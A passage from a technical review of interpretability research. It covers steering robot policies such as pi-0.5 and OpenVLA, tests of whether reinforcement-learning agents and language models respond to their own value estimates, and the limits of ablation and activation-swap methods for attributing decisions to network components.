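Removing one feature from pi-0.5 often did nothing in the study by Grant and colleagues, but almost always stopped the policy in the study by Jin and colleagues. The choice of features could explain much of this difference, because Jin and colleagues removed only the top three on each list and found that most random features were harmless to remove. Their autoencoders for the expert also had only as many learned features as the layer had activations. Those of Grant and colleagues had four to eight times as many, so each feature in them may have carried less information.

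### Slower, lower and higher

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) clamped ordinary neurons instead. Each neuron they studied multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the running total. They converted the fixed list into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary and labelled the neuron by its highest-scoring words, such as "slow" or "up".

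In OpenVLA, clamping groups of 10 or 20 "fast" neurons produced about 28% more gripper movement on average than clamping "slow" ones. The researchers ran ten simulated tasks ten times for each setting. They also tested a related model, pi-0-FAST, on a real arm with ten rollouts per condition. Clamping six "low" neurons lowered the arm's path, and clamping six "slow" ones reduced the predicted movement per step. Clamping the "high" or "fast" neurons had little effect, perhaps because the policy already moved about as high and as fast as it could.

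In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unmodified policy's actions, while the researchers recorded what the altered versions would have done. The test therefore doesn't show whether the robot would have completed the task at the lower speed.

Jin and colleagues also changed how high the robot lifted a bowl. Amplifying one learned feature in pi-0.5 by half raised the lift by 6.1 cm in one task, and amplifying another raised it by 7.2 cm in a second task, with success in all 50 trials. But the first of these came from a random sample, and a later test of a different feature on 30 new starting states raised the lift by less than 1 cm. When they used Häon and colleagues' method to steer a robot towards red or yellow chips, the results overlapped with those for random directions. Perhaps it is easier to change how an arm moves than which object it goes to, although the two groups also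 used different models and robots.

### Steering a policy back to the right object

In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing the object. They tested pi-0.5 on 15 simulated tasks that had unfamiliar backgrounds or object positions and that it sometimes completed and sometimes failed. For each task, they recorded up to ten successful and ten failed rollouts and trained linear classifiers on the action expert's activations to distinguish successes from failures. They then used the classifiers' weights as steering vectors and chose the steering strength for each task in trial runs.

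With 150 rollouts per task, steering raised average success from 44.4% to 66.2%, while steering in a random direction gave 44.0%. On two real-robot tasks with changed backgrounds, steering raised successes out of 50 trials from 12 to 22 on one task and from 6 to 16 on the other.

Three of the simulated tasks had objects in new positions. In one, the unmodified policy often picked up butter instead of the alphabet soup. With steering, it usually chose the soup, and success rose from 39.3% to 90.0%. Of the other two tasks, success rose from 32.0% to 43.3% in one and fell from 70.0% to 66.7% in the other.

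The soup result shows that the policy could still make the right movement after the objects had moved, but not that steering made the policy locate the soup. Lei and colleagues had trained the classifiers on this same task, so the vector might just push the arm towards the soup's new position. Moving the soup again and reusing the old vector would help settle this.

The vectors don't simply represent success either. The classifier's weights point towards states it labels as failures, yet on six of the 15 tasks, including the soup task, Lei and colleagues added the weights instead of subtracting them. They suggest that each vector tracks some quantity that can be too high in one task and too low in another.

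Their review of the failures suggests that both explanations for pi-0.5's trouble with unfamiliar scenes are partly right. In seven of the tasks, the policy mostly made a wrong choice, such as picking up the butter. In the other eight, it mostly moved imprecisely, for example by grasping an object badly.

### From one architecture to another

Lei and colleagues also applied their method to Cosmos Policy, a robot policy built on a video-generating model. Over eight tasks with 90 rollouts each, average success rose from 35.4% to 55.4%. But they had to steer all 196 action positions in the last layer, instead of one action position in every layer as in pi-0.5. Even within pi-0.5, a vector fitted to one kind of change didn't always help with another. One fitted to a task with a changed background raised success on the same task with swapped objects from 62% to 86%, but the vector from the soup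 task with swapped objects lowered success when only the background had changed.

Sparse autoencoders carry over less easily. Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and success fell to almost zero at three of the four layers they tried. Grant and colleagues saw the same at every layer but the last. Both groups blame the way OpenVLA picks its actions from fixed settings, since a small error can make it pick the wrong one and disturb later choices. The same procedure hardly affected pi-0.5 in Jin and colleagues' tests.

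Averaging activations over a batch of actions also affected the models differently. When Grant and colleagues used autoencoders that averaged, pi-0.5's success fell to 3%, compared with 81% for autoencoders that processed each action separately. SmolVLA did equally well with both, and X-VLA did better with averaging. Some of these differences depend on the procedure, because OpenVLA-OFT, whose success had also fallen sharply, mostly recovered in a spot check when the researchers kept the part of the activations that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct.

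Grant and colleagues moved the object in tests on a real robot arm, but they used only one model and one pair of tasks, so the other four models might behave differently.

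## Does a policy respond to its own estimate of future reward?

The maze, Heist and Sokoban networks all output a prediction of future reward alongside their action probabilities. In these networks, the prediction can't affect the action, but the activations it is computed from might. There is little causal evidence that they do. Several studies have found activations that track expected reward, but few have changed those activations and observed the effect on the policy, and the results of those few have other possible explanations.

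### How the estimate trains the policy

In actor-critic training, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates future reward. The two often share most of their layers, which turn the picture into activations h. A policy head turns h into a score for each action, and a value head also reads h and outputs a single number V(s), the value estimate for the current state s.

After each action, the training program compares what happened with what the critic expected:

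A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A is the advantage, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose V is 6 at a junction, the mouse goes up without finding cheese, and V is 8 on the next square. With γ = 0.99, the advantage is 0.99 × 8 − 6 = 1.92, so training makes "up" more probable at that junction. If V had been 5 on the next square, the advantage would have been −1.05 and "up" would have become less probable. Training also moves the critic's V(s) closer to r + γV(s′). PPO, the algorithm used to train the maze networks, combines such differences over several steps and limits how much each update can change the policy.

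The value estimate V shapes the policy during training because the program uses it to calculate advantages. After training, the program no longer calculates advantages, and the policy head takes the shared body's output h as input, not V. Ablating the value head therefore leaves every action probability unchanged. This would be true even if the policy depended heavily on expected reward, because the shared body could hold information about expected reward that both heads use. Researchers therefore have to look for value sensitivity in the shared body.

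### Agents that pick the highest estimate

Some agents do act on the estimate directly. They learn a value Q(s, a) for each action and take the action with the highest one:

a = argmax_a Q(s, a)

*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a Sokoban program that tries out sequences of moves in an exact model of the game, uses a value network to score the positions they lead to, and makes whichever first move has the highest resulting value. Changing the value network's output can therefore change which move the program makes.

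When an agent picks the action with the highest value, only the differences between action values matter. If left has a value of 0.9 and right has 0.8, lowering the value of left by 0.2 makes the agent go right, but raising both by 0.2 changes nothing. V(s) is a single number for the whole situation, so it doesn't show which action is better. A policy could still use it to change its behavior, for example by taking more risks when success looks unlikely.

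### Looking for a response in the shared body

One analysis, called attribution, divides the value estimate among the activations that produce it. Write the estimate as F(h). The simplest version multiplies each activation by the gradient of F:

attribution_i = h_i · ∂F/∂h_i

This fails when an activation has already had its full effect. Suppose an activation raises F by 0.1 per unit up to 5 and has no further effect above that. At 8, the gradient is zero and so is the attribution, although setting the activation to zero would lower F by 0.5. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient while all the activations grow from zero to their actual size:

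attribution_i = h_i · ∫₀¹ ∂F(αh)/∂h_i dα

In the example, this gives 0.5. Over the whole layer, the attributions add up to F(h) − F(0). They explain the estimate but not the action.

Another analysis checks how often the policy's most probable action leads to the state with the highest estimated value. Turner had asked readers to predict this rate for the maze network. A high rate would be weak evidence that the policy responds to the value estimate, because the policy and value heads learn from the same rewards. A mouse that heads for cheese for any reason will usually move to squares with a higher estimated value.

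The most direct test adds some change δ to the activations and compares its effects on the two heads:

sensitivity = TV( π(h + δ), π(h) ) / |F(h + δ) − F(h)|

TV is the total variation distance between the action probabilities. The difficulty is that a change that raises the estimate may also change something else. Imagine a body with two activations, c for a nearby coin and e for a nearby enemy, and let

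V = 0.8 + 0.1c − 0.1e

P(jump) = sigmoid(4e − 2)

With an enemy and no coin, the value estimate V is 0.7 and P(jump) is 0.88. Setting the enemy feature e to 0 raises V to 0.8 and lowers P(jump) to 0.12, so P(jump) changes by 7.6 per unit change in V. Setting the coin feature c to 1 instead raises V by the same amount but doesn't change P(jump), so the policy is responding to the enemy rather than to V. To show that a policy responds to its value estimate, a researcher would have to raise the estimate in several unrelated ways and get similar changes in action.

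### What the estimate depends on in CoinRun

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applied integrated gradients to a network that plays CoinRun. The network's last layer has ten units, one for the value estimate and nine for the action scores. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin, so its value estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level. After about two billion time steps of training, the agent failed about one level in 200.

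Hilton and colleagues attributed the estimate to the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where they found the features easiest to interpret. They reduced thousands of attribution maps to a few recurring directions, most of them close to single channels. They labeled each direction by looking at the parts of the game pictures that activated it most. The main directions responded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right.

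Coins usually raised the estimate and obstacles usually lowered it, but in one picture the buzzsaw direction raised it at one position and lowered it at a neighbouring one. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations between objects cause this. If a coin and a long wall both mark the end of a level, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, and the total would be the same. The sign of an attribution therefore doesn't reliably show whether an object is good or bad for the agent.

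The attributions also helped to explain some of the network's mistakes. Once, the crouching agent set off the buzzsaw detector, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single time step. Hilton and colleagues report that such errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. This hints that the estimate can fall without changing what the agent does, but the agent has little chance to react visibly in one time step.

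### Blinding the agent to an obstacle

To check their labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights. For a direction v, they calculated

P = I − v vᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix, and applied P to the weights of the next layer. That layer then receives nothing along v. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause, with 10,000 levels per row.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
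|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mainly harmed the ability it was meant to harm. The rise in collisions with enemies moving right may be a side effect of enemies changing direction. The agent was only partly blind to buzzsaws, since it hit far more of them when the researchers made them invisible. Repeating the edit made the agent at most about 50% blind to buzzsaws without harming other abilities, so the network must detect them in other ways too.

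These results show that directions found through the value estimate also affect the agent's actions. The policy still may not respond to value, because the edit removes information about buzzsaws before the network splits into its two heads, much like setting e to 0 in the example with the coin and the enemy. A researcher could get closer to an answer by lowering the estimate by the same amount through the coin direction and checking whether the agent becomes more cautious.

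### When the policy and the estimate disagree

Langosco and colleagues compared the two heads of their CoinRun agent, which had trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. Averaged over 950 pictures, the value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference to it.

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that moved to the highest-valued state would have stopped there or come back. The trained agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall.

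This is good evidence that the policy doesn't simply follow its own value estimate. But the agent could never pass the end wall in training, so moving right had never conflicted with staying near the wall. The experiment also changed the game rather than the network, so it can't show whether activations that carry the value estimate influence the policy in ordinary levels.

### Finding value in a policy

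An actor can carry information about value without a value head. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared agents whose actor and critic had separate bodies with agents whose actor and critic shared one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that sharing can cause trouble because the features that help to predict reward aren't always those that help to choose actions, and whichever objective dominates can make the shared layers less useful for the other.

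In games from the collection that includes Heist, giving the actor and critic separate bodies raised the information about future reward by 41% in the critic's activations and by 37% in the actor's. The actor's body wasn't trained to predict reward, but situations that call for different actions often differ in expected reward too, so an actor can pick up information about value as a by-product. Finding value in a policy's activations with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the policy uses it.

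The two bodies did specialise in other ways. The critic's body held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's body held 20% less. Hilton and colleagues saw a related effect in an agent trained on only 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as though the network had memorised how much time was left.

Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, silenced neurons in agents that moved an object around a square arena to a reward zone. They chose neurons whose activity at each position correlated with the value there. In four agents, performance fell as the researchers silenced more of these neurons.

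But value in this task depends on the object's position, so a neuron that tracks position can look like one that tracks value. In a separate experiment, when one half of the reward zone gave more reward than the other, the neurons' preferred positions shifted towards the more rewarding half. Reward therefore affects what these neurons represent, but silencing them may still have harmed performance by removing information about position. A drop in performance also doesn't show that the agent acted as though it expected less reward.

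Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the path channels in their Sokoban agent work partly as a value function, because the activations there determine which route the agent keeps. But the activations seem to represent whether a route works, not how much reward it will bring, since they don't reflect the route's length even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1. If they did represent expected reward, this would be the clearest case of value sensitivity in a game-playing agent, because editing the channels changes the agent's moves. Taufeeque and colleagues think the value head probably counts active squares in the path channels, which they could test by editing the channels and checking whether the value estimate changes.

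### Expected success in language models

Language models can learn from rewards described in their prompt without any change to their weights. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 70B play a small game of this kind, with two left-or-right choices per round. They modelled its choices with an algorithm that updates Q by the error

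δ = r + γ max_a Q(s′, a) − Q(s, a)

This is the advantage formula with Q in place of V. One sparse autoencoder feature in the middle of the network correlated with this error at 0.58. When the researchers set that feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned less reward and its choices fitted the algorithm less well. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation didn't make the fit worse.

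This is causal evidence, but it concerns the prediction error that updates an estimate of future reward, not the estimate itself. The control is also weak, because a feature unrelated to reward may have been inactive for most of the game. In a second task, Llama predicted another agent's moves. Switching off four features that tracked the error made its predictions worse, while switching off four control features barely affected them.

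In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, then identified the neurons that the probes relied on most. Zeroing the top 1% of these "value neurons" in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Zeroing random neurons instead left accuracy at 74.6%. In the one layer where they also tested factual recall, zeroing the value neurons changed recall by less than four percentage points.

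Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations. If the model used the selected neurons to judge its chances of success, lowering its estimate should make it check its work or try another method. The study instead measured a general loss of accuracy, which many kinds of damage could cause. Solving a maths problem also takes many more steps than recalling a fact, so small errors have more chances to accumulate.

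In the same study, the activations of other neurons tracked how much each paragraph of a solution changed the model's chance of success. The researchers used a probe on these activations to choose the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step. Accuracy averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% when paragraphs were chosen at random. As in the Sokoban search program, the estimate affected the action because the researchers had connected the two.

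The closest test of value sensitivity concerns whether a model chooses to answer a question. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the model's confidence is its expected reward for answering. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026). Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

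That result is correlational. The intervention, on Gemma 3 27B, used a steering vector built from 25 questions with a high confidence margin and 25 with a low one. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain on 66.5% of new questions, and steering towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%.

The effect is large, but the margin Kumaran and colleagues used was the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. The vector could therefore act directly on the choice to abstain, without changing the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. They attribute 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. However, they measure confidence with the same two probabilities, and the model picks whichever option is more probable, so this measure is almost the decision itself. They could avoid the problem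 by building the vector from the first round, when the model could not abstain, and testing whether it still changes abstention in the second.

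## When can a decision be attributed to one component?

An intervention can have a large, repeatable effect and still leave doubt about how it worked, as with the steering vector that made a language model abstain. This doubt matters most when someone wants to attribute a decision to one component.

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if its state alone can produce the behaviour. A component can be one without being the other. The online guide *Causal Evidence* treats ablation as a test of necessity and copying in activations from another input as a test of sufficiency.

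### Two channels with the same signal

Suppose a mouse can only go left or right, and its network has two channels, A and B, that are both active when the cheese is on the right and inactive when it is on the left. The mouse goes right with probability 0.95 if either channel is active and 0.05 if neither is. With the cheese on the right, ablating one channel leaves the probability at 0.95 because the other is still active, while ablating both lowers it to 0.05. A researcher who ablated one channel at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Activating A alone with the cheese on the left raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.95, so A is sufficient for the high probability of going right, but not necessary.

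The interaction term measures how far a joint effect departs from the sum of the separate ones:

I(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B)

E is the drop in the probability of going right when the researcher ablates the channels in brackets. Here the interaction is 0.90 − 0 − 0 = 0.90.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the total effect among the components. Imagine ablating the channels one after another, in every possible order. A channel's Shapley value is the average extra drop when its turn comes:

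φ(A) = ½ E(A) + ½ [ E(A, B) − E(B) ]

For the mouse, this gives 0 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.45 for each channel. The table compares this network with two others. In one, the mouse goes right only if both channels are active. In the other, each active channel adds 0.45 to the probability of going right.

| How the channels work | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
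| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Both are needed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.45 |
| Each adds half | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |

Shapley values improve on single ablations because they always add up to the total effect and always give redundant channels some credit. But they are the same for all three networks, so a researcher can't use them to identify the mechanism or to predict whether ablating A alone would stop the mouse from going right.

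Testing every combination of components would reveal the difference, but the number of combinations doubles with each component added. The 11 cheese-tracking channels in the maze network have 2,048 subsets, while the layer's 128 channels have more than 10³⁸.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran such a test on groups of 12 neurons (4,096 subsets per group). The study follows up a demonstration by Goodfire in which a language model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". The model had to identify Simba first to reach that answer. Removing 18 neurons made it answer "Simba" instead, while removing 18 random neurons did not.

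Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions of this kind for three smaller models. For each question a model could answer, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with random neurons never did. In those 28 cases, the smallest subset that reversed the preference had one to eight neurons. In 17 of them, two non-overlapping subsets could each reverse it alone.

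Yet only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had an interaction above the study's threshold. The two findings are compatible because Yavuz measured interactions on the models' scores, where effects roughly add up, while the preferred answer changes only when the combined effect exceeds the correct answer's lead. If that lead is 3 points and each of four neurons reduces it by 2, any two of them together reverse the preference, even though no pair interacts. Whether components count as redundant can therefore depend on whether the researcher measures scores or final choices.

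Separate subsets were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer led by less than 4 points, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test.

### Backups that start after an ablation

In the two-channel mouse, both channels are active before anyone intervenes. A backup can also start working because of the ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe this with a small formula:

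y = x + f(x, u)

Here, component x normally copies the input u, and a backup f equals 0 when x = u and equals u otherwise. Normally, x produces the whole output. When a researcher sets x to 0, f supplies u and the output stays the same.

Comparing the total and direct effects of an ablation reveals the backup. The total effect is measured with later parts of the network free to respond, and the direct effect with those parts held at their original activations. In the formula, the total effect is zero and the direct effect is the loss of the whole output.

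McGrath and colleagues ablated the layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the score that the favoured answer had lost. Part of this recovery came from another attention layer, whose contribution grew. The rest came from late layers that normally lower the favoured answer's score and lowered it less after the ablation.

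In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same with single attention heads, on general text and in several model families. They measured self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely from word to word, and the model sometimes did better without the head.

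Part of self-repair happens without backup components. The network rescales its running total of activations to a fixed size before computing the final scores, and an ablation usually makes that total smaller. If the total's size falls from 10 to 9, every remaining contribution counts for 11% more. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

Layers also counteract each other when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added, and cancels more when that layer adds more. Suppose a layer adds 1 to an answer's score and the next layer subtracts 0.3. Ablating the earlier layer removes both changes, so the score falls by 0.7. Rushing and Nanda's measure would count the 0.3 difference between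 the layer's contribution and this fall as self-repair, although no backup component took over.

Ablation is still useful because other components usually compensate only partly for the one removed, and researchers can also ablate a component together with its suspected backup. These studies concern language models, but many of the robot features that Grant and colleagues removed without effect may also have had backups.

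McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or the one that takes over when that one is removed. A researcher explaining how the network made a particular decision should credit the component that acted, but predicting whether its removal would prevent the behaviour requires including the backup too.

### States the network never reaches

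Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is, but an ablation can also exaggerate its importance. In another experiment, Yavuz gave a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions and for ten new ones.

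This shows that the model needs the neurons, but there is no sign that they help it choose the right city, such as Paris over Stockholm. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The activations are nearly constant across questions, typically varying by 0.12 around a size of 2.53. A comparison with random neurons couldn't have revealed this, because random neurons don't carry the constant signal.

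The oversized activation in the maze network and the uniform offsets in Heist raise the related concern that an intervention may work through a pathway that is inactive in normal operation. *Position* (2026) lists the absence of such pathways among the assumptions researchers make when they swap activations, and argues that they should state this assumption explicitly. Even a swap between real inputs can violate it if the swap replaces only part of a component.

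### Swaps through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network of three neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output y equals the input x. Only h₃ carries the signal. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ could affect it but is always 0.

With a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 5, swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should, and swapping h₁ or h₂ alone leaves it at 1. But swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the base's state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap uses a difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, to make h₂, which is normally 0, nonzero. The output alone can't distinguish it from swapping h₃.

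To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that the next weights map to zero, then swap activations along the rest. They tried this on GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model has to complete with the correct one of two names. They trained one direction in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the running total of activations. The table shows how much each swap reduced the correct name's lead. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name leads on average.

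| What they swapped | Reduction in lead (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in that layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Direction in the running total | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Without the ignored part, the direction in the layer lost most of its effect, while the direction in the running total kept most of its effect. Another warning sign is that swapping the single direction changed the output far more than swapping the whole layer that contains it.

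Several developers of distributed alignment search, the method that found these directions, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They point out that real activations vary in many ways that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation will usually include some of this variation. They calculate that even h₃ fails the test in the three-neuron network, because swapping along what is left of it gives 1.8 instead of 5.

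That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of h₃ shorter than the original direction. If the remaining part is rescaled to full length, it gives 5. The remaining part of the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions, but they argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

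Wu and colleagues also treat changing 4.2% of answers as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues consider a shift of nearly half the lead significant, since a few such components together could change the answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed about 4% of answers by editing the layer and 70% by editing the running total. The two groups therefore agree that the strong representation is in the running total, and disagree mainly about whether the weak one in the layer counts as a finding.

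### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks for linear directions, but a network might store a feature in a more complicated way. Researchers can allow for this with a more flexible alignment map, an invertible function that transforms the activations before the swap and converts them back afterwards.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between algorithm and network can be arbitrarily flexible, any algorithm that gives the right answers can be matched perfectly to any network that gives the same answers. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can lead to any output, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers. Because each input leaves a distinct state, a flexible enough map can identify the base and source inputs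 and write in a state that produces the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. With a flexible map, they matched an algorithm for the two-name task to language models with random weights and reached 100% interchange accuracy, even though the models couldn't do the task at all. With linear maps, accuracy came close to 100% only once the model had finished training.

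The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs. But the researchers measured accuracy on examples they hadn't used to train the maps, so testing on new examples of the same kind doesn't remove the problem. Allowing only linear maps helps, but this assumes that networks store features linearly.

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained maps only slightly more flexible than the usual rotations. One test looked for a feature that makes a singular subject's gender decide whether the verb is singular or plural, as in "the woman next to the counter are". No competent language model should follow this rule, but swaps along the direction found in the test changed the verb as the rule predicts. The map had linked a direction that separates "man" from "woman" to an unrelated one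 that steers the verb.

They found the same problem in a more plausible case, the carried 1 in addition, which ordinary trained directions had not isolated in Llama-3.1. Swaps made with their map changed the model's sums as though the carry had changed. Yet ablating the two directions involved only reduced the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. They could also use the carry to add amounts other than 10, which should not be possible in any sensible method of addition.

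Self-repair might explain the small drop from the ablation, as they acknowledge, but the odd amounts are harder to explain. A learned map could mislead a researcher studying a policy in the same way. If one direction distinguishes cheese on the left from cheese on the right without affecting the mouse's movement, and another direction steers the mouse, the map might combine them into a cheese feature that the policy never uses.

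### Several explanations for one network

Even without a flexible map, more than one explanation can pass every test. For example, a network could compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that not both are. It could also check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and answer "true" if either check succeeds. Both algorithms give the right answer on all four possible inputs.

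In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. In a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several consistent interpretations of a single circuit. Starting from candidate algorithms instead, they found that two different algorithms each matched the network with 100% interchange accuracy, and that each could be mapped onto several sets of neurons.

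XOR has only four inputs, so it leaves more room for rival explanations than a complicated task would. Yavuz's separate subsets suggest that a mechanism's location can be ambiguous in ordinary language models too. Joshi and colleagues describe the resulting mistake as finding one circuit that produces a behaviour and treating it as the only one.

Some later work adds requirements to narrow the choice. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats agreement under intervention as necessary for a valid interpretation, but looks for further criteria. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) requires each variable in the explanation to have its own block of learned coordinates, because agreement alone doesn't show where the network represents the variable. Separate blocks aren't enough either, since the flexible maps in the 2025 theorem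 also give each variable its own coordinates.

Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Two explanations may also be compatible because they describe the network at different levels of detail. But neither point supports the claim that one particular component made a decision if, in another explanation at the same level of detail, a different component made it.

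### Computing a signal or passing it on

*Causal Evidence* illustrates a general limit of interventions with the example of cutting a wire, which stops the signal even though the wire computed nothing. If channel 55 only copied the cheese's location from an earlier layer, ablating it or swapping its activations could have the same effect as if it had computed the location itself.

Repeating a swap at successive points in the network can show where a feature first appears. Wu and colleagues did this for the two-name task in GPT-2, where the model has to track which name came first. Swaps changed the answer as predicted in about 11% of cases at the input to the ninth of 12 layers, 48% at the output of that layer's attention heads, and 69% at the end of the layer. The ninth layer therefore adds most of this information to the position where the model gives its answer.

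A learned direction covering the 16 preceding positions reached only 3%. This is evidence against the possibility that the attention heads copied an already computed feature from earlier in the sentence, at least if a single direction can represent that feature.

The search also shows that whether a decision can be attributed to one component depends on the component's size. No single head in the ninth layer scored above 0%, and the two most important heads together scored below 20%. A researcher could attribute the decision to the layer's attention as a whole, but not to any single head.

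### Attributions based on size or brightness

Saliency maps are another common way to explain an agent's decision. They highlight the parts of a picture to which the network's output is most sensitive. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested explanations based on such maps by changing the game itself.

In the Atari game Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, saliency maps often highlight a tunnel through the wall, and researchers had inferred that agents learn to aim for tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel, the highlighting didn't reliably follow it. In another Atari game, Amidar, they changed the score shown on the screen. Different changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency maps stayed similar. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses to test.

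The strength of a feature inside the network can also be a poor guide to its effect on the output. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two unrelated features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists, and each feature determined exactly one output. Yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer, and a plot of the two main directions of variation showed almost no trace of the hard one.

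A researcher who ranked features by their strength in that layer would have called the hard feature unimportant. The same could happen in a policy if a simple feature, such as wall colour, varied more strongly in the activations than the route to the cheese.

### Which claims survive?

"Channel A caused the move" can mean several things, and the two-channel mouse example shows why each meaning needs its own test. In the table, mediation means that some of the effect of the cheese's location on the move passes through A.

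| Claim about A | Test | Either channel is enough | Both channels are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Activate only A with the cheese on the left | True | False |
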